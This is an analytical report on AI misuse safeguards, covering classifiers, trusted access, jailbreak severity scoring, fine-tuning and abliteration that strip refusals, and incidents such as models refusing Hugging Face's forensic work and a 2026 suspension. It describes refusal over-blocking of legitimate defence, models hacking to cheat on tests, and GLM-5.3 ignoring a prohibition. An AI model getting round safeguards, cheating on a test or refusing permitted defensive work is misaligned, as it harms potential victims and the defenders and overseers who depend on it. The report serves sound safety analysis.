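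Attackers can respond by splitting the job across separate conversations, as GTG-1002 did. This takes more time, makes mistakes more likely, and works less well for tasks that need all the material at once. Judging requests by their context therefore probably catches careless attackers more often than careful ones. To tell a careful attacker from a defender, the provider may need information from outside the conversation, such as a verified identity.

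### The investigators at Hugging Face

After a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, these safeguards hindered the company's own investigation. Hugging Face wanted AI agents to work out what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 recorded events left by the intruder. This meant submitting real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the intruder's remote-control software to a model. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) blames the resulting refusals on safeguards that could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

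Fortune (2026) reported that the company later identified the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work". According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the safeguards did not distinguish between analysing an exploit and launching one.

The investigators ran their replacement, GLM-5.2, on their own machines. They used it to reconstruct the sequence of events, list the passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attack data, including credentials, inside the company.

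The dual-use argument explains only part of this failure. Some of the requests were ambiguous, because a criminal could ask a model to take apart somebody else's exploit to reuse it. But much of the work was reading the records of an attack that had already happened, which is far more useful to a victim than to an attacker. Anthropic lists log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering as benign uses that Fable 5's classifiers are not meant to block. It says any such blocks are probably false alarms caused by a "safety margin" that it made larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The margin blocks some harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

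Hugging Face describes refusal training and classifiers together as guardrails, so it is unclear how much each contributed to obstructing the investigators.

Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it when it published its disclosure, but it pointed out that no usage policy had restrained the attacker, while safeguards on hosted models had delayed its own response. OpenAI later reported that its models had broken in to find information that would let them cheat on their test. Hugging Face advises defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and checking a capable model they can run themselves, but it does not treat the episode as an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

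Hugging Face can follow this advice more easily than most victims can. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion weights, and running it takes expensive hardware and people who know how to set it up. A small hospital that hit the same refusals during an attack might have no fallback. One incident doesn't establish how often this happens, but it shows that the defenders in the D × b term can lose help when they need it most.

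### Two models from Z.ai

The models available to attackers and defenders differ widely in what they refuse. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined the model that Hugging Face had turned to. CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), the US government body that tests AI models, downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own servers and tested its refusals in three ways.

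| Test | Design | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious cyber requests | 30 single requests with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose, with and without the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks | It refused most of them, even with the jailbreak. |
| Exploit development | 10 tasks of up to 300 messages each, in which the model works as an agent to build an exploit for a known flaw | It never refused. |
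| Sensitive biology questions | A private set of questions, with and without a public jailbreak | It answered more often, and in more detail, than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models. |

The first two results fit the idea that refusals respond to signs of harm. The malicious requests stated their purpose, while the exploit tasks did not and supplied a version of Google Chrome's browser engine and the update that fixed its flaw. CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent help with attacks when nothing in the request is openly malicious. But one test used single questions and the other used long tasks with tools, so the missing statement of purpose may not fully explain the difference. Ten tasks is also a small sample. A model that randomly refused a quarter of such tasks would refuse none of the ten about 6 percent of the time.

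Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. This limits what a malicious actor gains, because an answer can comply with a request and still be of little use. For the biology questions, CAISI measured only compliance and detail, not whether the answers were correct.

CAISI tested the American models, Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, as the public gets them, with any classifiers the developer had set up. It ran GLM-5.2 without added protection, as someone who downloads it would. The results therefore describe what users of each model encounter, and are a poor guide to which company trained better refusals. The GLM-5.2 results are also a lower bound on what someone with the model's weights could get from it, since CAISI used only prompts and left the refusal training in place.

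GLM-5.3 came out two months after GLM-5.2. Z.ai had delayed it by two weeks for extra safety testing, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The security company Irregular then ran the official release through 13 simulated attacks that drew on real incidents. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). To complete an attack, it had to choose a route into a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on each other and recover from failures.

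GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Realtid notes that the first open-weight model to complete any scenario was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, in August. The leading American models did much better in separate, non-identical tests, with GPT-6 Astra completing nine of ten scenarios and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completing all twelve. Those models evidently did not refuse the scenarios they completed either, so GLM-5.3 is not the only model willing to carry out simulated attacks. The difference for a malicious actor is that the American models' providers can put further safeguards around them.

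GLM-5.3 turned down Anthropic's openly harmful requests, but it refused none of the 13 scenarios. A model might reasonably treat an attack on a test network as an authorised exercise. But a real attacker can describe a real network as a test network, and the model has limited means of checking. The missing refusals are more serious than they would have been in an older model because GLM-5.3 is more skilled. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which describes the test suite, gives particular weight to what models enable low-skilled operators to do. These operators once had to fix a model's mistakes and combine its answers, and a model that can complete every step of an attack removes much of that work.

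Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 follows explicit prohibitions. It told the model not to reproduce computer code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. The rule was about a test and unrelated to harm, so this is only indirect evidence about refusals. Still, a business that tries to make up for weak refusal training by adding "do not help with attacks" to the system instructions would be relying on the model to obey a similar prohibition.

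## What controls on access can and cannot prevent

The provider of a hosted model does not have to rely on the model's refusals alone. Classifiers, account monitoring, identity checks and withdrawal leave the weights unchanged but add a second obstacle, because a harmful answer has to get past both the model and the provider:

chance of harmful help = chance that the model complies × chance that the provider's checks then miss it

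If the model complies with 1 percent of harmful requests and the checks miss 5 percent of those, one harmful request in 2,000 succeeds. The 5 percent has to be measured on requests that the model has complied with. A cover story that works on the model may also work on the checks, so a miss rate measured on ordinary harmful requests can be too low.

### How the controls work

A classifier is usually smaller than the model it protects, and a provider can retrain it without changing that model, so repairing a classifier is faster than repeating refusal training. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company retrained its biology classifier. Staff rewrote the rules on which biology topics to block, took comments from experts inside and outside the company, and produced training examples that followed the rules. They then checked that the retrained classifier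 still caught harmful requests.

A classifier that checks a model's answers can catch a request with a well-disguised purpose if the answer is plainly dangerous. But because the classifier is smaller than the main model, it may be unable to interpret some requests that the main model can.

Monitoring can look across several conversations, which is how Anthropic found GTG-1002, but only if the provider keeps them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that customers of Claude Fable 5 must let the company keep their data for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks. Anthropic admits that this is a real drawback for customers, some of whom pay for services that keep no data.

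The table matches each control to a weakness of refusal training.

| Control | Weakness it covers | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | The model complies by chance or because of a jailbreak. | Requests and answers that also look harmless to the classifier |
| Monitoring across conversations | Someone splits a job into innocent-looking parts. | Parts spread over accounts that the provider has not connected |
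| Bans | Someone keeps trying after a refusal. | The same person with a new account |
| Identity checks | The model cannot know who is asking. | Someone using a false, borrowed or stolen identity |
| Trusted access | Attackers and defenders send the same text. | A verified user who means harm or loses control of the account |
| Patches | A working jailbreak spreads. | Jailbreaks the provider has not heard of |
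| Withdrawal | The provider has no repair ready. | Answers that users already have |

### One model with two levels of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable to the public with the strongest safeguards it had ever applied. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for using its models in cyber defence.

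Anthropic said at the time that Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, while Fable offered attackers nothing unique. If so, the difference comes almost entirely from the safeguards. A security tester who asks for a working exploit may get one from Mythos if they are a Glasswing partner. On a public account, a classifier should stop Fable from answering, and the service then tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, a less capable Claude model. Different weights can therefore answer the same text x, depending on which account it comes from and how the classifier labels it. In effect, Anthropic has removed part of the safety gap for customers it has chosen.

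Such a split also restricts people with harmless questions, as happened in biology. Anthropic judged that Fable could significantly help someone trying to develop a biological weapon, so it launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Even questions about a blood test or a school topic could be sent to a weaker model. In August the company replaced the classifier with a more precise one, which cut these switches by about 85 percent in its own tests. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design are still sent to the weaker model, so Anthropic concedes that professional researchers can't yet use Fable for their work. A separate verification programme gives life scientists access to Mythos and other Claude models with looser biology safeguards.

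Trusted access addresses the dual-use problem by restricting who can send requests. In an invented example, 1,000 people want help with an exploit, and 10 of them are attackers. A verification process admits 90 percent of the honest people and 5 percent of the attackers. That lets in about 891 honest users and, on average, 0.5 attackers, so the attackers' share falls from one in 100 to roughly one in 1,800. But each attacker who gets in has a stronger model to work with, and the 99 honest people who are turned away go without it.

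### Four categories of cyber use

For Fable's cyber classifiers, Anthropic sorts requests by how much they offer attackers compared with defenders.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading antivirus software, moving stolen data out of a network | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development, security tests of industrial machinery or payment systems | Block for now |
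| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find, testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, installing updates, investigating an intrusion, teaching | Allow; any blocks are probably mistakes |

The first category includes some things that defenders do regularly, such as evading antivirus software to see whether it works. Anthropic prohibits this anyway because the potential harm is high and real attackers do it often. Anthropic plans to block the second category only until it can better limit access to people it knows are legitimate.

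Much of the third category falls within Fable's safety margin. The margin reduces the number of dangerous requests that the classifiers miss. It also limits the harm from some jailbreaks, because a trick that moves the boundary slightly may only unblock something fairly harmless.

### A worked example

Even an accurate filter has trouble when harmful requests are rare. The following figures are invented. A filter catches 95 percent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of all others. Among 1,000,000 requests, 10 are harmful. On average the filter catches 9.5 of those, and it also flags

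0.005 × 999,990 ≈ 5,000

innocent requests. Only about one flag in 530 is a real catch. A person who spent five minutes on each flag would need ten weeks of full-time work to get through them.

The provider could run a second filter with the same error rates over the flagged requests. If the two filters made their mistakes independently, about 25 innocent requests and 9 harmful ones would remain, which one person could check in an afternoon. Together, the filters would miss nearly 10 percent of harmful requests, up from 5 percent with one filter. In practice, the second filter would probably clear fewer innocent requests, because it is likely to make many of the same mistakes as the first.

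Now take the attacker's side. Each harmful request has a 5 percent chance of getting through, so the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Banning an account the first time the filter catches a request reduces the attacker's chance of success to 5 percent per account, because a caught request can't be followed by another. An attacker with 20 accounts still has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one request through. Getting one through takes 20 accounts on average, so if each new account requires c in money and effort, the first success requires about 20c. Bans force the attacker to obtain new accounts instead of simply trying again, and identity checks make those accounts harder or more expensive to obtain.

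All of this assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next. This assumption can overstate or understate an attacker's chances. A filter will probably treat the same text the same way every time, so 20 identical requests may be no better than one. But attackers can learn from being blocked, and a wording that has worked once is likely to work again. Suppose an attacker needs three harmful answers from a single account. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting all three before a ban is 0.05³, or one in 8,000, but if one wording reliably fools the filter, the chance is close to that of finding the wording.

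The 95 percent is also an average, so a filter could catch every request about one kind of attack and miss nearly every request about another. It would do little to stop someone who wanted help with the second kind.

If the provider in the example banned users at the first flag, about 5,000 honest users could lose their accounts for every million requests. A provider that waits for repeated flags or a human review bans fewer honest users, but gives attackers more attempts.

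Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11 percent of those appealed. That percentage doesn't show what share of all bans were mistaken, because a fraudster with thousands of accounts has little reason to appeal and an honest user may go elsewhere instead. The total number of bans also doesn't show how many dangerous people were stopped, because Anthropic also bans accounts for being in an unsupported country or belonging to someone under 18, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026). The same article reported in April that the company had begun asking some users to prove their identity.

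### The suspension of June 2026

On June 12, three days after the release of Fable and Mythos, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government cited national security, and Anthropic said the letter gave no details. The company believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, and it later identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had got past Fable's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

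Anthropic tested whether the jailbreak gave an attacker anything new. It found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5 (one of its small models), could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic therefore called the jailbreak minor, saying that it had unlocked only routine defensive work. That description fits the flaw-finding better than the exploit, because under Anthropic's own rules Fable should not generate exploits.

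The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned to the public the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

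Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop every leading company from releasing models. If the test results are right, its argument is strong, because attackers could get the same help from eight other models if Fable were withdrawn. The government may have been worried about what else the jailbreak could unlock. Even a jailbreak that unlocks a harmless ability is evidence of a gap in the safeguards, and three days after release nobody could be sure how large the gap was. Anthropic's test results covered only the one technique in the report, but it could also point to thousands of hours of testing by government bodies, outside firms and its own staff, none of whom had found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of cyber tasks.

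### Measuring how serious a jailbreak is

Part of the trouble in June was that companies and officials had no common way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since published a draft scale, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores a cyber jailbreak on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** how far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
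- **Breadth:** on how many different attack tasks does it work?
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with language models does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker get hold of the technique?

The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the result, for example if the jailbreak has already exposed a severe flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it.

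If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it before anyone knew about it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw. The Amazon finding would probably also score zero, if Anthropic's comparison with other models holds.

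Measuring a jailbreak's severity against existing tools makes sense when deciding whether to withdraw one model. But if several companies release equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, every company can give its own jailbreak a low score because it adds little to what the other models already provide. The score also depends on which models reviewers use for comparison and whether those models had to be jailbroken to give the same answer.

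### How long safeguards take to defeat

The best outside evidence on whether safeguards are improving comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models. Its staff look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests. By December 2025 they had found one for every system whose safeguards they had tested. The jailbroken systems answered forbidden requests about as accurately as a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

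AISI tested the safeguards of two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first system's safeguards, using a publicly known weakness. Getting past the second system's safeguards took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new technique. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

Seven hours is still only a working day for an expert, and results from two systems don't establish a trend. AISI chose biology, one of the most heavily defended subjects, and found that jailbreaks in other subjects were often much easier to find. Even in biology, simple, widely available techniques worked on some recent systems. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that the tests measured whether a system complied, which doesn't establish that the answer was correct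 or that a novice could have used it.

More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. AISI found that capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097) across the models in a public competition. It attributes the variation mainly to how much work each company puts into its defences. A malicious actor who can choose among providers can therefore look for a model that is capable and poorly defended.

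Expert hours may also become a poor measure of how hard a safeguard is to break. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can do the searching, the next attacker may need only computing time to break a safeguard that takes an expert a day. However, Anthropic reports that testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable in thousands of hours, which suggests further progress since AISI's comparison. The two results can't be compared directly, because the thousands of hours are a total for several teams and many of the tests concerned cyber tasks.

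AISI expects the cost of building a model with any given ability to keep falling until somebody offers that ability without safeguards. In its view, strong controls on the leading systems would give defenders time to use the ability first and prepare for its misuse.

### Work that could support biological weapons

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which working scientists had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It believed no private company had published such evidence before. The company withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries, and it did not claim that the scientists meant harm. Most of what they did could also serve medicine.

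The first case began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project aimed to make the chikungunya virus, which causes severe and lasting pain, spread more easily and escape immune defences. The application presented the work as civilian, but a military institute was to carry it out. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. The platform used a service that kept no data, so its customers' conversations could not be reviewed later.

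Anthropic banned the accounts in May. The operator returned within days and soon had subscriptions under new identities. The platform also began sending other companies' models the biology questions that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator had described the task as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

In the second case a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. The classifiers on stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher did all of it on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the weakest models Anthropic offered. The company estimates that Claude mostly provided clerical help with data, study plans and writing.

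The controls did much less in the other three cases. A customer of another reseller got Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The application's stated aim was to weaken a virus, but knowing which genes weaken a virus can also help someone strengthen one. The classifier did not block the work. In the last two cases, researchers used Claude to design or redesign toxins, mostly for medical purposes, and met few obstacles. The classifier was built to keep novices away from known mass-casualty weapons, but these researchers were experts working on new molecules.

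CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports Anthropic as saying that the cases provide evidence of capability but cannot show real-world use. Anthropic wrote that about laboratory-style tests of models, not the cases. It presents the cases as evidence, which such tests can't supply, that real institutions are doing sensitive work and go to some trouble to use Claude for it. It does not take them as a sign that a biological attack with Claude's help is imminent. In a review of 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

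Outsiders cannot check these judgements without the names and conversations that Anthropic withheld. The estimate of how much Claude helped also comes from Anthropic. But the report describes several failures of Anthropic's controls, which the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

Anthropic concludes from these cases that it can safely offer its models' strongest biological abilities only through trusted access. This would address resellers and anonymous accounts. It would do less about the scientists, who were apparently real researchers in credible institutions and might pass an honest check of their qualifications. A provider would also have to judge the institution and the project, and even the applicant may not know what the work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of scientists believed their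 research was basic or defensive.

### Harmless pieces and finished products

Dividing a job into harmless-looking pieces remains one of the most effective ways around these controls. Anthropic found an Iranian actor who used free accounts across 16 organisations to build surveillance malware. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but did less well when the actor broke the work into small web-development tasks and continued them in later sessions. A provider can connect such tasks if it can connect the accounts, but it has little evidence for connecting free accounts that share only a purpose.

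Catching someone late may also leave them with most of what they wanted. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all, and before the ban the group had built simulation tools that work without Claude. They test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. In another case, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The platform runs on local computers with a local model, so Anthropic could stop the consultant's development work with Claude but could not switch off the platform.

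### Fine-tuning services

Customers who fine-tune a hosted model can change its behaviour without having access to its weights. AISI warns that fine-tuning access can create weaknesses that are difficult to repair.

In the 2023 paper *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. The model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, also lost much of its refusal training when they fine-tuned it. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets weakened both models' refusals too, but less.

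Both models are long out of date, but the second finding explains why screening the training data isn't enough. A provider can reject openly harmful examples and still end up hosting a model that refuses less than the original. Unlike the publisher of an open-weight model, the provider can also test the altered model before the customer uses it, run classifiers on its answers, and delete the altered weights if something goes wrong. Classifiers are especially useful because the customer's training does not change them.

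### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training a new model on a hosted model's answers, can copy many of the original's abilities, but the provider's classifiers and account controls don't apply to the new model. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can pass on dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the answers contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning skill is useful in them too. If that is right, a filter for dangerous topics can't stop distillation from passing on those abilities.

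The provider can still look for unusual patterns of use. Anthropic attributes its largest case, which involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, to the Chinese company Alibaba. At its peak, the operation sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one large pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. Anthropic bases its attributions on its own records, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

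Safeguards can protect one model's answers without stopping a developer from trying another model. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to collect Fable's answers to cyber tasks before releasing its own model, GLM-5.3, but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. Anthropic found no such attempts against Mythos 5, which is not publicly available.

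### Stolen weights

Someone who stole the weights would bypass every control in this section. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so the thief would also bypass the restrictions that keep most customers from using Mythos.

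## What changes when the weights are public

Anyone can download an open-weight model because its developer publishes the files, but a thief would have to break into Anthropic to get the weights behind Fable and Mythos.

### What a downloader gains

The provider runs classifiers, account monitoring and identity checks with its own software and staff, so they don't come with the download. A private copy has only the model's own refusals as a safeguard.

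Those refusals are also weaker protection against a downloader, who can keep retrying with no account to lose. If the model complies once in a hundred attempts, a script can make the hundred attempts overnight for the price of the electricity. Repeated attempts help most with tasks where a computer can check the result, such as whether an exploit works on a test machine. They help less with a laboratory protocol, because someone who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one gains little from a hundred answers.

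Adam Hadley runs Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works against terrorist activity online. In *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), he points out that a government worried about a hosted model can get its provider to switch it off, as happened with Fable 5 in June, but that no provider can switch off a model once it has been downloaded.

The release of GLM-5.3 shows how quickly a developer can lose control over a model. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks, during which it gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments. Z.ai was then in much the same position as Anthropic with Mythos. Once the weights were public, anyone could bypass the partner programme. Any weakness later found in the model's refusals will remain in every existing copy, even if Z.ai fixes it in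 a successor.

Many downloaders lack the hardware to run a large model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* notes that running an altered GLM-5.3 at a workable speed would take enormous computing power. Hadley calls size "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", because it stops mattering once somebody with large enough machines runs the model for other people. Downloaders can also rent the machines, but that again involves a company that could ask questions. Hadley wants such companies to check customers who run stripped models at scale.

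### Why refusals come off while knowledge stays

Anyone who downloads the weights can also remove the model's refusals. FAR.AI did this to Llama by fine-tuning it. Another method, abliteration, edits the weights directly.

As a network processes a request, it builds an internal description of it as long lists of numbers, covering the topic, the language, the kind of answer the user wants and much else. Refusal training adds a signal meaning "decline this" to the description, and the later stages of the network learn to act on it. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues looked for this signal in 13 open-weight chat models. In each model, they found that it had a simple form that was much the same for many kinds of harmful request. When they suppressed the signal, the models mostly stopped refusing. When they added it to harmless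 requests, the models refused those too, which is good evidence that the signal causes refusals rather than just accompanying them.

Dangerous knowledge has no comparable signal. A model's knowledge of viruses is bound up with its general knowledge of biology, and both depend on the same reasoning skills. Someone who wanted to delete the dangerous knowledge would have to find it and remove it without damaging the knowledge and skills connected to it. Refusal training, by contrast, comes late and changes comparatively little in the model, so there is less to undo.

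The single signal is a simplification, because later research, some of which Hadley cites, found that several independent signals can each produce a refusal. Hadley also writes that removal becomes harder and less certain as models grow. It still works on very large models, though. In July 2026, Vadym Hadetskyi and colleagues reported experiments on Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights.

Altering a model can also apparently remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests without removing its understanding of why they are dangerous. Kumari describes an example that Anthropic published, in which an altered GLM-5.3 identified the risks of a harmful instruction and then followed it.

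### Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3

On September 29, 2026, Fasano and colleagues published Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, which covered both the official release and a version they had abliterated.

The official version of GLM-5.3 refused more than 90 percent of openly harmful requests. After abliteration, it refused about 3 percent on JailbreakBench, 2 percent on HarmBench and 12 percent on StrongREJECT, three standard sets of such requests, according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*. Even a 12 percent refusal rate is little obstacle to someone who can ask again. Tom's Hardware reports a single figure of 6 percent, roughly the average of the three, and 14 percent for the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash.

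According to ITmedia, the alteration took about 2,200 GPU-hours (hours of running one specialised chip) and cost about $4,400, or $2 per GPU-hour. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost at about $1,200. A small criminal group could afford either amount. The work evidently didn't need specialists in the technique, since DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, Çinli yapay zekâ GLM-5.3 konusunda uyardı* reports that Anthropic's researchers had no previous experience with it. But they were professional AI researchers, and an ordinary criminal might take longer or fail. Most people would never have to try, though, because several developers had published altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its release.

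The altered model kept nearly all its skill. It did as well as the original on tests of scientific ability and lost a few percent on some of the cyber tests. Multiplying ability by willingness, as FAR.AI did, gives an idea of how little that loss matters. Let C be the official model's ability at some harmful task. On openly harmful requests it complied less than 10 percent of the time, so its effective dangerous capability was below 0.1C. If the altered version complies 97 percent of the time and has lost 3 percent of its ability, its figure is

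0.97 × 0.97 × C ≈ 0.94C

which is more than nine times as high.

That calculation assumes that the user states a harmful purpose, but attackers can lie. When Anthropic's researchers presented a harmful task as an authorised exercise, the official version engaged with it 64 percent of the time. A technique that interfered with the model's reasoning raised this to 92 percent. Abliteration raised it from 64 to 100 percent, a much smaller gain than when the user states a harmful purpose. ITmedia cautions that these rates come from different test conditions, and that the 100 percent rate doesn't mean the safeguards always fail.

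The exploit tests compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview about five months earlier and given it only to selected defenders because it could build complete exploits on its own.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: complete exploits for known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google Chrome | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
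| Binary Exploitation, Anthropic's own test: taking full control of how a program runs | 4% of 100 tasks | 6% of 100 tasks |

GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on the second test, and Tom's Hardware reports that two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also scored zero. Vonk writes that Anthropic takes this as a sign that GLM-5.3 has crossed a threshold.

These samples are small. If the 410 attempts were independent, two equally good models would differ by six or more successes about half the time, so the first row is no evidence that Mythos Preview is better. Four and six successes are also too few to rank the models. The zeros are more informative, because a model with a true success rate of 4 percent would fail all 100 tasks only about 2 percent of the time (0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.017). The improvement over GLM-5.2 is therefore probably real.

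One worry about the first test is that GLM-5.3 may have seen the known flaws it uses in training. Irregular found a similar problem in a different test, where the model had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. Pogorelec reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined. Memory can't fully explain Anthropic's results, though, because GLM-5.3 also found flaws that nobody had reported. In one session, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention over a day, it found several new flaws in a popular browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported these flaws to the software's maintainers. In another session, GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into an exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention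 and $20.40 of computing at Z.ai's prices.

The low success rates on the benchmarks are also less reassuring when a private user can make as many attempts as the hardware allows. An exploit builder who succeeds in 12 percent of attempts needs about eight attempts per success, if the attempts are independent. In practice, the successes may cluster on a few easy flaws, and more attempts at a hard one might achieve nothing.

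Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it gains commercially if customers or governments come to distrust open weights. Tom's Hardware notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published the study. Anthropic also chose the tests and built one of them. But outsiders can check the central claims more easily than Anthropic's claims about its own users, because they can download GLM-5.3 and test it. CAISI had already published its own assessment of the model's cyber skills, and Kumari reports that the two sets of capability findings broadly agree. The abliteration finding is consistent with what FAR.AI found with Llama. The comparison with Claude is the weakest part of the study, since Anthropic tested Claude with all its safeguards on and nobody outside the company could abliterate it.

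### A benchmark for terrorist misuse

Tech Against Terrorism's Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark compares altered and unaltered models. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that the organisation tested 162 models and ranked 134 of them for the second edition, published in October 2026. ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo* reports that the researchers put a little over 200 requests to each model in three versions, for a total of 627. The user claimed to be a terrorist in one version, presented the request as a clandestine operation in another, and claimed to be a safety researcher in the third.

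Each model got a score out of 100 for how consistently it refused, with more weight on the more severe subjects. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, a model failed for "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or a score below 90". Of the 134 models, 81 failed, another 51 gave some useful advice, and two, both from Anthropic, provisionally passed.

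A model fails the test if it slips even once on a mass-casualty subject, so the headline that three in five models failed is little guide to how bad the typical model is. The rates are more helpful. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that users who declared themselves terrorists got a usable answer just under 2 percent of the time, while users who said they were researchers, without having to prove it, got one 16.9 percent of the time. Hadley said that a model that behaves like this "has been made polite".

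Open-weight models that still had their safeguards seem to have done about as well as closed models. CBS News reports that open-weight and closed models scored similarly, while ENTER.CO writes that the big companies' closed models did better on average.

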